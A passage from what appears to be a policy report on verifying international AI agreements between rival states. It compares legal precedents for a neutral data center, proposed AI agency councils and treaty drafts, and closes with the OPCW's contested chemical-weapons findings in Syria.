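The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of reactor fuel, at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Member states can draw on it if they cannot get fuel elsewhere, the IAEA said when it signed the host agreement in August 2015. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* reports that representatives of China, Russia and the United States attended the ceremony, so rival powers can evidently accept the same site for something sensitive. The bank took nearly nine years to set up. The IAEA's board approved it in December 2010, the agreement came into force in January 2017, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. By April 2023 the reserve held 90 metric tons, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023).

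Under the agreement (*On the ratification of the Agreement*, Republic of Kazakhstan, 2016), the IAEA owns and controls the uranium. Kazakh law applies on the site except where the agreement sets its own rule, and Kazakh courts have jurisdiction over what people do there. But no court can proceed against the IAEA or its property unless the IAEA waives its immunity, and no authority may search or confiscate that property.

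Outsiders need the consent of the IAEA's Director General to reach the uranium, with three exceptions: Kazakh safety and security inspectors, the local company that operates the store, and emergency crews. The operator must log each of these visits and report it to the IAEA. That is enough for uranium, which is just as useful after an inspector has looked at it. But model weights lose their value to State A once somebody has copied them, and a log would reveal the visit only afterwards. A data center would therefore need fewer exceptions, and escorts from both rivals for anyone who came in under one.

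The staff rules would carry over better. Kazakhstan may not arrest IAEA officials or prosecute them for official acts, even after they leave the job. Kazakh citizens on the IAEA's staff are protected from prosecution for official acts but not from arrest, so a neutral center would have reason not to give the host's citizens access to secrets. Kazakhstan also may not censor or intercept the IAEA's messages, so under the same rule a local judge could not lawfully stop the center from sending out a ruling.

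Kazakhstan can end the agreement by giving notice at least a year before the current ten-year term expires; otherwise, it renews automatically. If the agreement ends, the IAEA pays to move the uranium out of the country, but Kazakhstan pays if its own breach forces the move. A host of verification computing that breached similar terms would also have to pay, but probably little compared with what a rival might offer it for a leading model.

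The IAEA's property is exempt from Kazakh import and export bans, but the IAEA has to list it 90 days before it crosses the border. This clause would be a nuisance if a data center accepted it for drives, because it would delay every check of State A's record by three months.

The larger difficulty is that this form requires an international organization to hold the premises. The IAEA had existed for decades before the fuel bank, but the two states would have to create an AI body or persuade an existing one to take on this role.

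### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Two states that did not want to wait for an organization could use a treaty between governments. Estonia has one with Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of its land, population and business registers in a data center so that the government can keep working if an attack destroys the servers at home. The two countries signed the treaty in June 2017, and Monaco opened a similar site in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

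Luxembourg's government told its parliament that Estonia's "data embassy", as these sites are called, is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on diplomatic relations, does not apply to it. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, the Estonian lawyer Laura Kask explains that it was uncertain whether a server room could count as a diplomatic mission, and that Estonia did not want a court to decide the question.

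The treaty, printed in *Projet de loi portant approbation* (Chambre des Députés, 2017), therefore states the protections itself. No Luxembourg official, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, which is presumed in a fire or other dangerous emergency. Estonia's equipment has "immunity from every form of legal process", and its data have the status of state archives, which nobody may search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send them by diplomatic courier.

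Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, overstated Estonia's rights over its data embassy in Luxembourg when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Estonia leases the room from Luxembourg, and the treaty is governed by international and European Union law, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg's law. Disputes between the two governments go to three arbitrators.

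Either country can end the treaty with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then give the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorized representative. If nobody can tell who that is, as might happen if a foreign army occupied Estonia, Luxembourg must guard the data as it guards its own archives.

Returning everything to its owner works for Estonia because it is the only guest state. A drive in a neutral data center might hold State A's weights alongside State B's hidden tests, and handing it to either state would expose the other's secrets. A treaty for such a center should instead require that both states watch every drive being destroyed before the machines leave.

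The lease raises a similar problem. If State A held it alone, it could turn away State B's inspectors. If the two states held it jointly, the host's officials would need approval from both to enter. The treaty would also need to cover personal immunity, which Luxembourg did not give to anyone who works with Estonia's servers. Such immunity hardly matters for backup copies, but without it a local court could summon human assessors.

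### Statutes that apply foreign law

Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Kingdom of Bahrain, 2018) lets a customer from a designated foreign state store its data in a designated Bahraini data center under the "exclusive jurisdiction of the competent courts and competent public authorities" of its home state. The Bahraini cabinet designates the states and data centers, and the decree requires no treaty with the customer's government. If a court in the home state issues a final order to disclose or preserve the data, Bahraini authorities have to enforce it on request.

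The decree would be a poor basis for a neutral center because its definition of customer content includes "any computational results". If the customer were a developer from State A, the result of the check might count as customer content, which would give State A's courts exclusive jurisdiction over a ruling against that developer. An independent institution could be the customer instead, but the decree covers bodies that exist under the law of a foreign state, and it is doubtful whether an organization created by treaty would qualify.

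The decree also protects only data. It does not prohibit entering the building or give machines or staff immunity. The cabinet can remove a state or a data center from its list at any time, and the protection then lasts another 120 days.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, which the regulator CST (2025) released for comment in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve a foreign government alone, and Saudi officials could enter it only in emergencies such as a fire, according to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025). An extended hub would have an approved operator responsible for the hub's compliance. In a virtual hub, which would resemble Bahrain's model, the courts of the customer's home state would have authority over the customer's data. Private and extended hubs would each require a treaty with the guest government, so for them the law would mainly provide a basis for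 negotiation.

Under the draft law, Saudi Arabia would keep the right to act against hosting in a virtual hub that it reasonably thinks could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*). State A could easily claim that a finding that it had cheated was harmful to it. The Saudi cabinet could also end any hub agreement to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased. The law was still a draft as of May 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026).

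| Arrangement | Who may enter | Whose courts have jurisdiction | If the host withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA fuel bank, Kazakhstan | The IAEA, Kazakh inspectors, the operator and emergency crews | Kazakh courts, but not over the IAEA or its property | A year's notice before a ten-year term ends |
| Estonian data embassy, Luxembourg | Estonia and emergency crews | None over the equipment; arbitrators between the two states | 24 months' notice |
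| Bahrain's decree | No special rule | The customer's home courts, over its data only | 120 days of further protection |
| Saudi draft, private hub | The guest government, and Saudi officials in emergencies | Set by treaty | Set by treaty |
| Saudi draft, virtual hub | No special rule in the published summaries | The customer's home courts, over its data only | 120 days or longer |

Al Tamimi & Company (2025) draw the distinction in the last column between the two Saudi hubs.

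The notice period affects whether the center could finish a check. At the earlier estimate, a machine with about 260 GPUs would need a year to rerun 4,600 sampled steps. If the host withdrew as the check began, 120 days would be enough for about 1,510 of them. The chance of catching a state that had falsified 0.1% of its record would drop from 99% to

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1510} \approx 78\%.$$

With Luxembourg's 24 months, the center could finish and still have a year to move.

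Notice periods protect the center only if the host keeps to the agreement. If the host sends in soldiers, the center can ask for arbitrators, but under the Kazakh agreement choosing them could take a year, and the host would have the data for most of that time. A right to destroy the encryption keys would be a better defense against a raid, and the treaty should say that destroying them during a raid is not a breach.

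### A Scottish court in the Netherlands

The best-known case of hostile governments taking a dispute to neutral ground is the Lockerbie murder trial, which a Scottish court held in the Netherlands. On December 21, 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Scottish prosecutors accused two Libyans. Libya refused to surrender them to Britain or the United States, and those governments refused to give Libya the evidence it would have needed to try them itself (*Trial of Lockerbie Suspects Before a Scottish Court in the Netherlands*, 1998). State A and State B would be in much the same position over the weights and the hidden tests.

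The deadlock lasted from 1991 until August 1998, when Britain and the United States offered a trial before a Scottish court in the Netherlands. The court sat at Camp Zeist, a former air base, with three Scottish judges in place of a jury, and otherwise followed Scots law. Once the governments had agreed on the idea, the legal work went quickly. The treaty between Britain and the Netherlands came into force in January 1999, less than five months after the offer.

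The treaty, *Verdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en het Verenigd Koninkrijk* (Tractatenblad, 1998), made the Netherlands responsible for security outside the court. Dutch officials needed the consent of the court's registrar to enter on duty, except in an emergency when they could not reach the registrar or a deputy in time. The judges and prosecutors had diplomatic immunity. The Dutch could not arrest a witness for anything he had done before he arrived, and this protection ended 15 days after the court no longer needed him. Britain paid all the costs and made a deposit before each quarter.

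Dutch law applied on the premises, but the court could make its own rules there, and those rules overrode Dutch law. If the Netherlands thought a rule went too far, the rule stayed in force until the two governments settled the matter. A neutral data center should have the same clause, because otherwise a host could delay a check just by disputing the center's rules.

In January 2001, the court acquitted one of the accused and convicted the other, who lost his appeal on March 14, 2002. The treaty ended the next day, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, 1998). A center set up for one dispute could also close once that dispute was settled, which would make it less attractive to spies than a permanent one.

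Article 26 was a serious weakness in the treaty because it let the Netherlands take "such measures as it may consider necessary" for its national security. The host alone judged what was necessary, and no arbitrators could overrule it. This did no harm in a murder trial, but a host government under pressure from State A could cite such a clause to close the center halfway through a check. The two rivals should insist on a host that will give up this right, or at least one that will let them destroy the data before it closes the center.

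The Lockerbie site was neutral, but the court belonged to one of the governments involved in the dispute. Libya was not a party to the treaty. The United States had not signed it either, so the outcome would not bind it, as Klip (1999) pointed out in *Lockerbie Trial in the Netherlands*. The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Libya, and in Resolution 1192 it ordered Libya to send the suspects and promised to suspend the sanctions once they arrived. The Council could not put such pressure on the United States or China because each has a veto, so both rivals would have to sign a treaty on AI verification.

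The neutral site in the Netherlands made the trial possible after seven years of delay, but it did not make everyone accept the verdict or end doubts about the judges and the evidence. Hans Köchler, one of the observers nominated by the UN, called the judgment politically influenced. In 2003 Libya took responsibility for its officials' actions, and it paid compensation, but in 2007 a Scottish review commission found that there might have been a miscarriage of justice.

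### When the machines are not neutral

Crypto AG sold encryption machines from Switzerland to more than a hundred governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies had rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. The German service left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

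In November 2020, the Swiss parliament's committee for intelligence oversight reported that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, apparently because they suspected the company's ties to the West. China would therefore not trust hardware just because it was Swiss.

Legal immunity could protect a rigged machine, because if nobody may enter without the operator's consent, even an honest host state cannot inspect the equipment. The treaty should therefore give both rivals an explicit right to inspect it, which none of the agreements described here needed to do.

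A host may also have little say over the company that runs the data center. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data that it controls abroad. A host's promise not to ask for the data does not release the provider from that order, so no company from either rival should operate the center.

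American export controls apply to advanced AI chips even outside the United States, so moving them from one foreign country to another can require an American license. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that limited how many of these chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies and partners, but not Switzerland or Singapore. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most of it took effect.

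A center with a few hundred chips would probably have stayed below any such limit. License conditions are more likely to cause trouble. The United States might forbid Chinese inspectors to take the chips apart, or refuse to replace broken ones shortly before a check that it expected to lose. The host has no control over these licenses, just as Kazakhstan could exempt the IAEA only from Kazakh export bans. The exporting state would therefore have to commit in the treaty to license the original chips, a stock of spares and any later move to another country. State A may also need to license the export of its own weights, and the treaty should treat a refusal to do so as a refusal to answer the challenge.

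Finally, somebody could bomb the center. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Bahrain's decree on foreign data could not protect the center from drones, and Brookings notes that no agreement with a host can guarantee a data center's physical safety.

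A center that only checks training records would be a less obvious target. But the strikes also set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Officials may enter without asking in an emergency such as a fire, so someone who wanted to get in might need only a small fire or a false alarm. The center could reduce this risk by cutting off the decryption keys whenever an alarm goes off.

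### Which country could host it

A suitable host should be a state that neither rival can coerce and that has experience with immunities for foreign institutions. It should also be able to get chips, be reasonably far from a likely war, and want to host the computing.

Some countries want to host similar arrangements. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Swiss State Secretary Alexandre Fasel promoted Switzerland's neutrality and stability to governments looking for a place to keep data and AI systems abroad. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, also spoke as a prospective host (Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, 2026). In May, the Forum and the consulting firm Bain published a framework for hosting agreements. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, it recommends that operators log every access request so that an independent body can review it, and that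 the parties rehearse moving the data out. These rules are sensible, but the framework is meant for a guest and host on good terms, and neither official offered to check one rival's training claims for another.

| Country | Offer so far | Relevant experience | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Hosting other states' data and AI systems | UN offices and many international organizations in Geneva | Crypto AG; sanctions against Russia since 2022 |
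| Malaysia | Hosting other states' data centers | Little with comparable immunities | Untested as a host for rivals' secrets |
| Luxembourg | Already hosts Estonia and Monaco | The data embassy treaties | A member of NATO |
| Kazakhstan | None for AI | The IAEA fuel bank | Borders China and Russia and depends on both |
| Singapore | No public offer known | An INTERPOL center for cybercrime | Regular use of its bases by the US Navy; close trade ties with China |

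Singapore is thus only a speculative host for now, although it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing and hosted the 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. Its dependence on both powers could make it careful to treat them equally, or it could give in to whichever pressed harder. Kazakhstan has the most relevant agreement, but the United States would be unlikely to send the weights of a leading model to a country between China and Russia.

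Switzerland looks like the strongest candidate of the five. It has publicly offered related services, it has long experience writing host agreements, and the first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva. China would have good reason to bring up Crypto AG, and the best answer would be for Switzerland to supply the building and the guards but none of the computers.

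## Powers proposed for an international AI agency

Even with a neutral data center to run the computation, State A and State B would need somebody to receive complaints, order checks and decide whether either had broken the agreement. Several authors would give these jobs to an international AI agency. Klein and Patrick (2024) recount that in spring 2023 OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a counterpart of the IAEA for superintelligence. That July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined an organization that would set standards and might also monitor compliance, alone or with industry groups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes an agency that would harmonize and monitor national rules.

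Agreeing that an agency should monitor something is easier than specifying what it may decide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which draws lessons from the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), lists core powers and decisions among the subjects for future work.

Two of these powers, making findings of fact and making compliance decisions, are easy to confuse. A finding of fact is a conclusion about what happened or what a computation produced, for example that step 612,407 of State A's record is false. A compliance decision is a judgment that State A has broken the agreement. In most treaty organizations, a permanent expert staff called the technical secretariat makes findings of fact, and a council of governments makes compliance decisions. The proposals differ mainly in how the council votes and whether the accused state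 can block it.

### A council of two rivals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete draft treaty with fifteen articles. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt AI development before it produces systems that could wipe out humanity. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty.

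The draft bans training runs of more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (the additions and multiplications that make up training) and requires permission for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Some existing models needed more than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit.

In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It acts only if both agree. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body serves as the technical secretariat, which receives declarations, coordinates inspections and keeps a list of permitted training methods. The Council appoints and can recall the body's Director-General, who serves a four-year term, and either Council member can veto the body's decisions. Scher and colleagues start with only these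 two countries so that the Council can respond quickly, and because no agreement would work without them.

Article XI sets out what happens when one state suspects another.

1. Any party to the treaty may raise a concern. It informs the accused state, the Director-General and the Council.
2. The accused state acknowledges this within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to help adjudicate.
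4. The Council may ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. The Council decides whether there was a violation. If there was, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

The complaining state may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Both Council members have to approve the request, and the host country must then let the inspectors in within 24 hours. The complaining state and the accused state both approve the individual inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

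Scher and colleagues hope that these short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act on their own. But the deadlines apply only to the accused state's reply and to access for inspectors. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's ruling and provides no appeal.

### What the draft takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention

Much of this procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW carries out. The Convention gives an accused state ten days to answer a request for clarification, and Scher and colleagues halved that because AI moves faster. They also kept the Council's freedom to help settle a dispute by whatever means it thinks fit, and its power to recommend remedies such as sanctions. The Convention encourages states to refer suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. Scher and colleagues mention this in their commentary, but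 their Article XI does not provide for any court.

The draft's challenge inspections are also presented as modeled on the Convention, but they reverse its most important rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Under the draft, the Council has only two members, and both must approve an inspection. If one of them is the accused, it can stop the inspection by itself.

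### One dispute from complaint to ruling

Suppose State A and State B are the two Council members. State A declares a training run of one million steps with $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations each. The total is $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is below the banned level but needs permission. State A gives its code and data to the technical body for supervised review, and inspectors from both states approve the run in writing at the training site.

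State A has actually trained the model for two million steps, or $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is over the ban's limit. It ran one million of those steps in advance on undeclared machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most the draft allows in one place without monitoring, need about a week for $10^{22}$ operations, so the hidden half would take 16 chips about 60 weeks. Partway through the declared run, State A switches to the weights from the hidden training, which leaves one false step in its record.

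State B hears about this from an informant and complains. On the fifth day, State A replies that its record is accurate.

The draft does not mention a dispute game, but one would fit in two places. Under Article VII, one way to check a declaration is to rerun the declared work, with the technical body coordinating. The body can also ask State A for copies of the model saved during training, so it could do the second run that State B cannot. If its result differed from State A's, the two could search for the false step in a closed technical session under Article XI, ending with the one-step check.

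This would work only if the technical body had started its rerun while State A was still training. For a 60-day run, the search would take only a little over three days with 20 saved states per round, as in Verde, so State A and the technical body could find the false step before State A's explanation was due.

The one-step check then shows that State A's number is wrong, but the technical body can only recommend, and the Council must decide by consensus whether there was a violation. The draft makes no exception when a Council member is the accused, so State A can block a finding against itself. It could also have stopped the process sooner by vetoing the rerun or refusing to agree to the technical sessions. If it prefers to look cooperative, it can blame a faulty chip, and the draft has no rule for deciding whether that is true.

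State B would have good evidence but no ruling. The evidence would still be useful, because Article XII lets a state act on "credible evidence" without waiting for the Council. If State A agreed to publish the three numbers in the last step, other governments could also confirm the arithmetic.

State B also has the quieter option of refusing to approve State A's next large training run until State A explains the false step, since inspectors from both powers must approve every run above $10^{22}$ operations. The draft is much stronger before training, when a deadlock prevents State A from proceeding, than afterward, when a deadlock means State A faces no penalty. However, State B could abuse the same power to delay an honest rival, and State A would probably retaliate.

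It would help to change the voting rule slightly, so that the technical body's finding of fact stands unless both Council members agree to set it aside. State A could no longer block a finding alone. The World Trade Organization has had a similar rule since 1995. A panel's report takes effect unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States and China both accepted this for trade. Appeals turned out to be the weak point, because the United States blocked new appointments to the appeals body, which had too few members to hear cases from December 2019. A losing government could then stop a report from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody could hear. An AI treaty should either allow no appeal on matters of arithmetic or specify what happens if nobody can hear one.

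The draft also needs a clearer rule about secrets. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both powers without filtering it. Its literal wording covers the saved copies of State A's model. Article XIII denies states access to models they did not train, but it deals with the technical body's tests of finished models. State A would be foolish to hand over its weights, code and data unless a treaty explicitly exempted them from this requirement.

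Most of these difficulties disappear if the accused is any other country, because it has no vote on the Council and the two powers may well agree about it. Scher and colleagues' Council would therefore work better as a referee for other countries than for the two powers, whose disputes matter most.

### A council of fifteen

A closely related draft gives the decision to more countries. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on the agency's Executive Council, and all the parties elect ten more members for two-year terms. If the Executive Council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it votes.

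| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 41 members | The United States and China | 15 members |
| Who finds the facts | Technical Secretariat | Coalition Technical Body | Technical Secretariat |
| Vote on matters of substance | Two thirds of all members | Both must agree | A majority of those voting, after 24 hours without consensus |
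| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three quarters of members object | Both must approve | A majority must approve |
| Body above the Council | Conference of all parties | None | Conference of all parties |

No member has a veto on the larger Council, so State A cannot stop a ruling by itself. With a quorum of ten members, six votes could be enough to find a violation. The Conference, in which each country has one vote, considers the compliance matters that the Council reports to it. This gives the losing side a kind of second hearing, but before governments rather than judges.

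With a majority vote, the Council will always reach a decision, but it may have little to do with the evidence. State A and State B would both campaign for the votes of the ten elected members, and a country that depends on State A for trade might vote that a false step is true. Neither rival seems likely to let six other governments rule on its most valuable technology. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join a treaty only if it serves their interests, which is presumably why their own Council has two members.

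The one-step check could make a majority vote less arbitrary if the treaty barred the Council from voting on the arithmetic. Members would vote only on what a false step meant and what should follow from it.

### Certifying governments instead of models

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that each country's own regulator license and inspect its AI companies. Foreign inspectors would have no role at leading AI companies. An International AI Organization would check whether each country had written the agreed standards into law and could enforce them, and would certify countries that met both conditions.

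International bodies for aviation and shipping work in a similar way, and so does the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The Task Force judges countries by 11 defined outcomes and publishes lists of those that do badly.

The certificate matters because certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade laws a condition of certification. Governments usually have to decide to punish a violator, and each would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, the punishment would happen by default, and a government would have to change its laws to avoid imposing it.

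The main advantage is secrecy, since no foreign official gets access to State A's weights or code. But if State B disputed a claim about a particular model, State A's own regulator would rerun the training and do the one-step check, and State B would have to take its word for the result. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency to an elevator inspection company. He said that a sign announcing that the owner had inspected the elevator himself might be less credible. They use the comparison to argue for international monitoring of companies whose governments ask for it, but it applies equally to a government that vouches for its own companies.

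Certification can therefore catch a country whose regulator is weak. It is much less useful against a government that cheats together with its companies, which is the worst case Cankaya plans for. It also covers only civilian AI, so State A could move a forbidden training run into a military program.

Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is encouraging evidence that certification gets governments to adopt rules, but it gives little indication of whether certification would expose a government that lied about a secret project.

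They would also allow leading states to assess each other directly, as the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses other countries' air safety oversight alongside the international aviation body. State B could then make its own assessment. They admit that other states would probably object, and that such assessments could make the organization's certificate less valuable.

It is still undecided who would vote on certificates. The agency could reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. It could also be a private nonprofit, like the organization that manages internet domain names, or a partnership between governments and companies. If board seats were reserved, State A and State B would both have one, and a vote on a certificate for either could deadlock in the same way as a ruling by Scher and colleagues'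 Council.

### Safety institutes and auditors

States could also build on existing bodies. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would require models trained with more than a set amount of computation to pass audits. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

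Two rivals would have trouble relying on such a network. Their own institutes would probably disagree about a disputed record, so the decision would fall to other countries' institutes. China was not a founding member of the existing international network in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's counterpart to these institutes mainly represents the country in international discussions and did not appear set up to test leading models itself. It is a coalition of existing Chinese institutions, some of which may have the necessary skills, but it would need a new mandate to rerun anyone's training.

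The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with AI institutes first build the technical capacity for verification together, while the United States uses its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This fits what the United States and China are already willing to do. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that their governments do not coordinate on regulation, standards or enforcement, but that joint research has survived and even grown.

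*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. An independent auditor, rather than the rivals, could establish the facts, which would improve on two institutes that each answer to their own government. But State A and State B would still have to agree on who appoints the auditor. And since an audit report only establishes facts, they would also have to agree on who decides what to do about a bad one.

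Shih and colleagues, a group that includes both Chinese and Western researchers, ask how to turn a broad goal into a concrete, checkable claim. They describe three complementary ways to check it, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. In their abstract, they propose no new agency, only further work with the public authorities and companies concerned. This caution is understandable in a paper meant to be useful in both capitals. It also suggests that researchers in the two countries can more easily agree on how to check a claim than on who should rule on it.

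### Whether the two powers need an agency

Harack and colleagues leave open whether verification needs an international agency at all, and there are good reasons for doubt.

One objection to modeling an AI agency on the IAEA is that the two would differ most importantly in whom they inspect. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers support it because they all want to keep the weapons from spreading. In AI, the two leading powers would themselves be inspected. Trager and colleagues add that these powers' interests conflict, because each would see inspections as a chance to learn about the other's best companies. They also note that the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics is likely to decide the outcome and the response may be too slow for AI.

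The IAEA's inspection rules do not bind the leading nuclear powers, which is a strong argument against copying the agency, but other treaties did bind them. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States and Russia to declare their chemical weapons and let international inspectors verify their destruction. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries carried out hundreds of inspections on each other's territory in the first few years. These precedents support inspections between rivals more than they support a council that rules against one of them.

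In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager report finding no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also argue that some of the difficulties in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. As an alternative, they revive the early nuclear-age idea of an international monopoly on the technology, which would need less intrusive monitoring but could require states to give up some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to tell which approach is most feasible.

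If they are right about the history, the two powers may never agree on a limit, and a referee would have nothing to decide. That is an objection to limits on AI more than to any particular referee. The powers might still agree to report how much computation they use without capping it, and those reports would be training claims that somebody could dispute.

Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that one global agency could hardly deal with all the different problems AI raises, and that the UN's divided members would pull it in different directions. His objections hold for an agency that covers all of AI, but one that only stores commitments, reruns training and reports the results would have a much narrower job.

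Finally, the two powers may prefer to deal with each other directly. START I and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no agency, and each side verified the other's compliance itself. The current dialogue between the United States and China and its emergency channel for AI incidents, the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, are also bilateral. Direct dealing keeps secrets among fewer people and can start sooner than a new agency could.

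Without a third party, however, State B's evidence remains one government's accusation against another. Other countries would have little basis for deciding whether to join State B in sanctions. The two governments would also still need someone to store the commitments and run the machines, since neither will let the other do it alone.

The two positions are closer than they look. Without the technical body, Scher and colleagues' draft would leave two governments negotiating with each other. The body provides an archive, trained staff and a second runner, and it does not need a vote on compliance to do so. The two powers would give up very little to such an agency, and they could set it up under a bilateral treaty. The difficult concession would be letting its findings on the arithmetic stand when one of them objects.

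## How findings of the chemical weapons inspectors were contested

The OPCW has published findings of fact that powerful members rejected. The fullest example is its work in Syria, where inspectors first had to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and later who had used them.

All 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention are members of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties. The smaller Executive Council handles business between sessions. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors.

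### From a sample to a finding

In Syria the inspectors worked as follows.

1. They collected samples with their own equipment, sealed them and filmed the process while Syrian representatives watched.
2. The samples traveled to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff opened and split them in front of a Syrian representative. Syria received a portion, which its own chemists could analyze.
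3. Other portions went to two designated laboratories, outside laboratories that the OPCW has approved. Each reported which chemicals it had found.
4. The inspectors combined these results with interviews, measurements and expert calculations in a report to the member states.
5. The Council or the Conference could then decide what the report meant for Syria's compliance.

A sample's chain of custody is the record of who held it at each moment. If the record has a gap, the accused state can say that somebody tampered with the sample.

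To be designated, a laboratory needs accreditation under the quality standard ISO 17025. The OPCW (2026) also requires it to have taken at least three of the last five official proficiency tests and passed its last three. Atas describes a test in which a laboratory gets six samples and has 15 days to identify the chemicals in them. It fails if it reports a chemical that nobody added or sends its report late. Three A grades, or two As and a B, count as a pass, and the OPCW (2021) may suspend a laboratory that fails.

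The accreditation covers chemical warfare agents and related compounds. Chlorine use is harder to confirm because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical and reacts away within hours of release. The laboratories can only look for the changes it caused in nearby wood, concrete and cloth.

### The evidence from Douma

On the evening of April 7, 2018, reports spread of a chemical attack on Douma, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus besieged by government forces. Witnesses later put the death toll at 43. Syria accused the rebels of fabricating the incident. On April 14, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian military sites in response. The OPCW's fact-finding mission entered Syria the same day, so the three governments had acted on their own conclusions before the inspectors took any samples.

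Security problems kept the mission out of Douma until April 21. By then residents had buried the dead, and witnesses said that many people had been able to reach one of the two gas cylinders supposedly used in the attack. That cylinder lay above a hole in the concrete on the roof terrace of the building where most of the victims had died. The other lay on a bed in a second building, under a hole in the ceiling.

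According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019), the mission collected 129 samples and had 44 analyzed. The laboratories found no nerve agent, but they did find bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol in wood, where neither occurs naturally.

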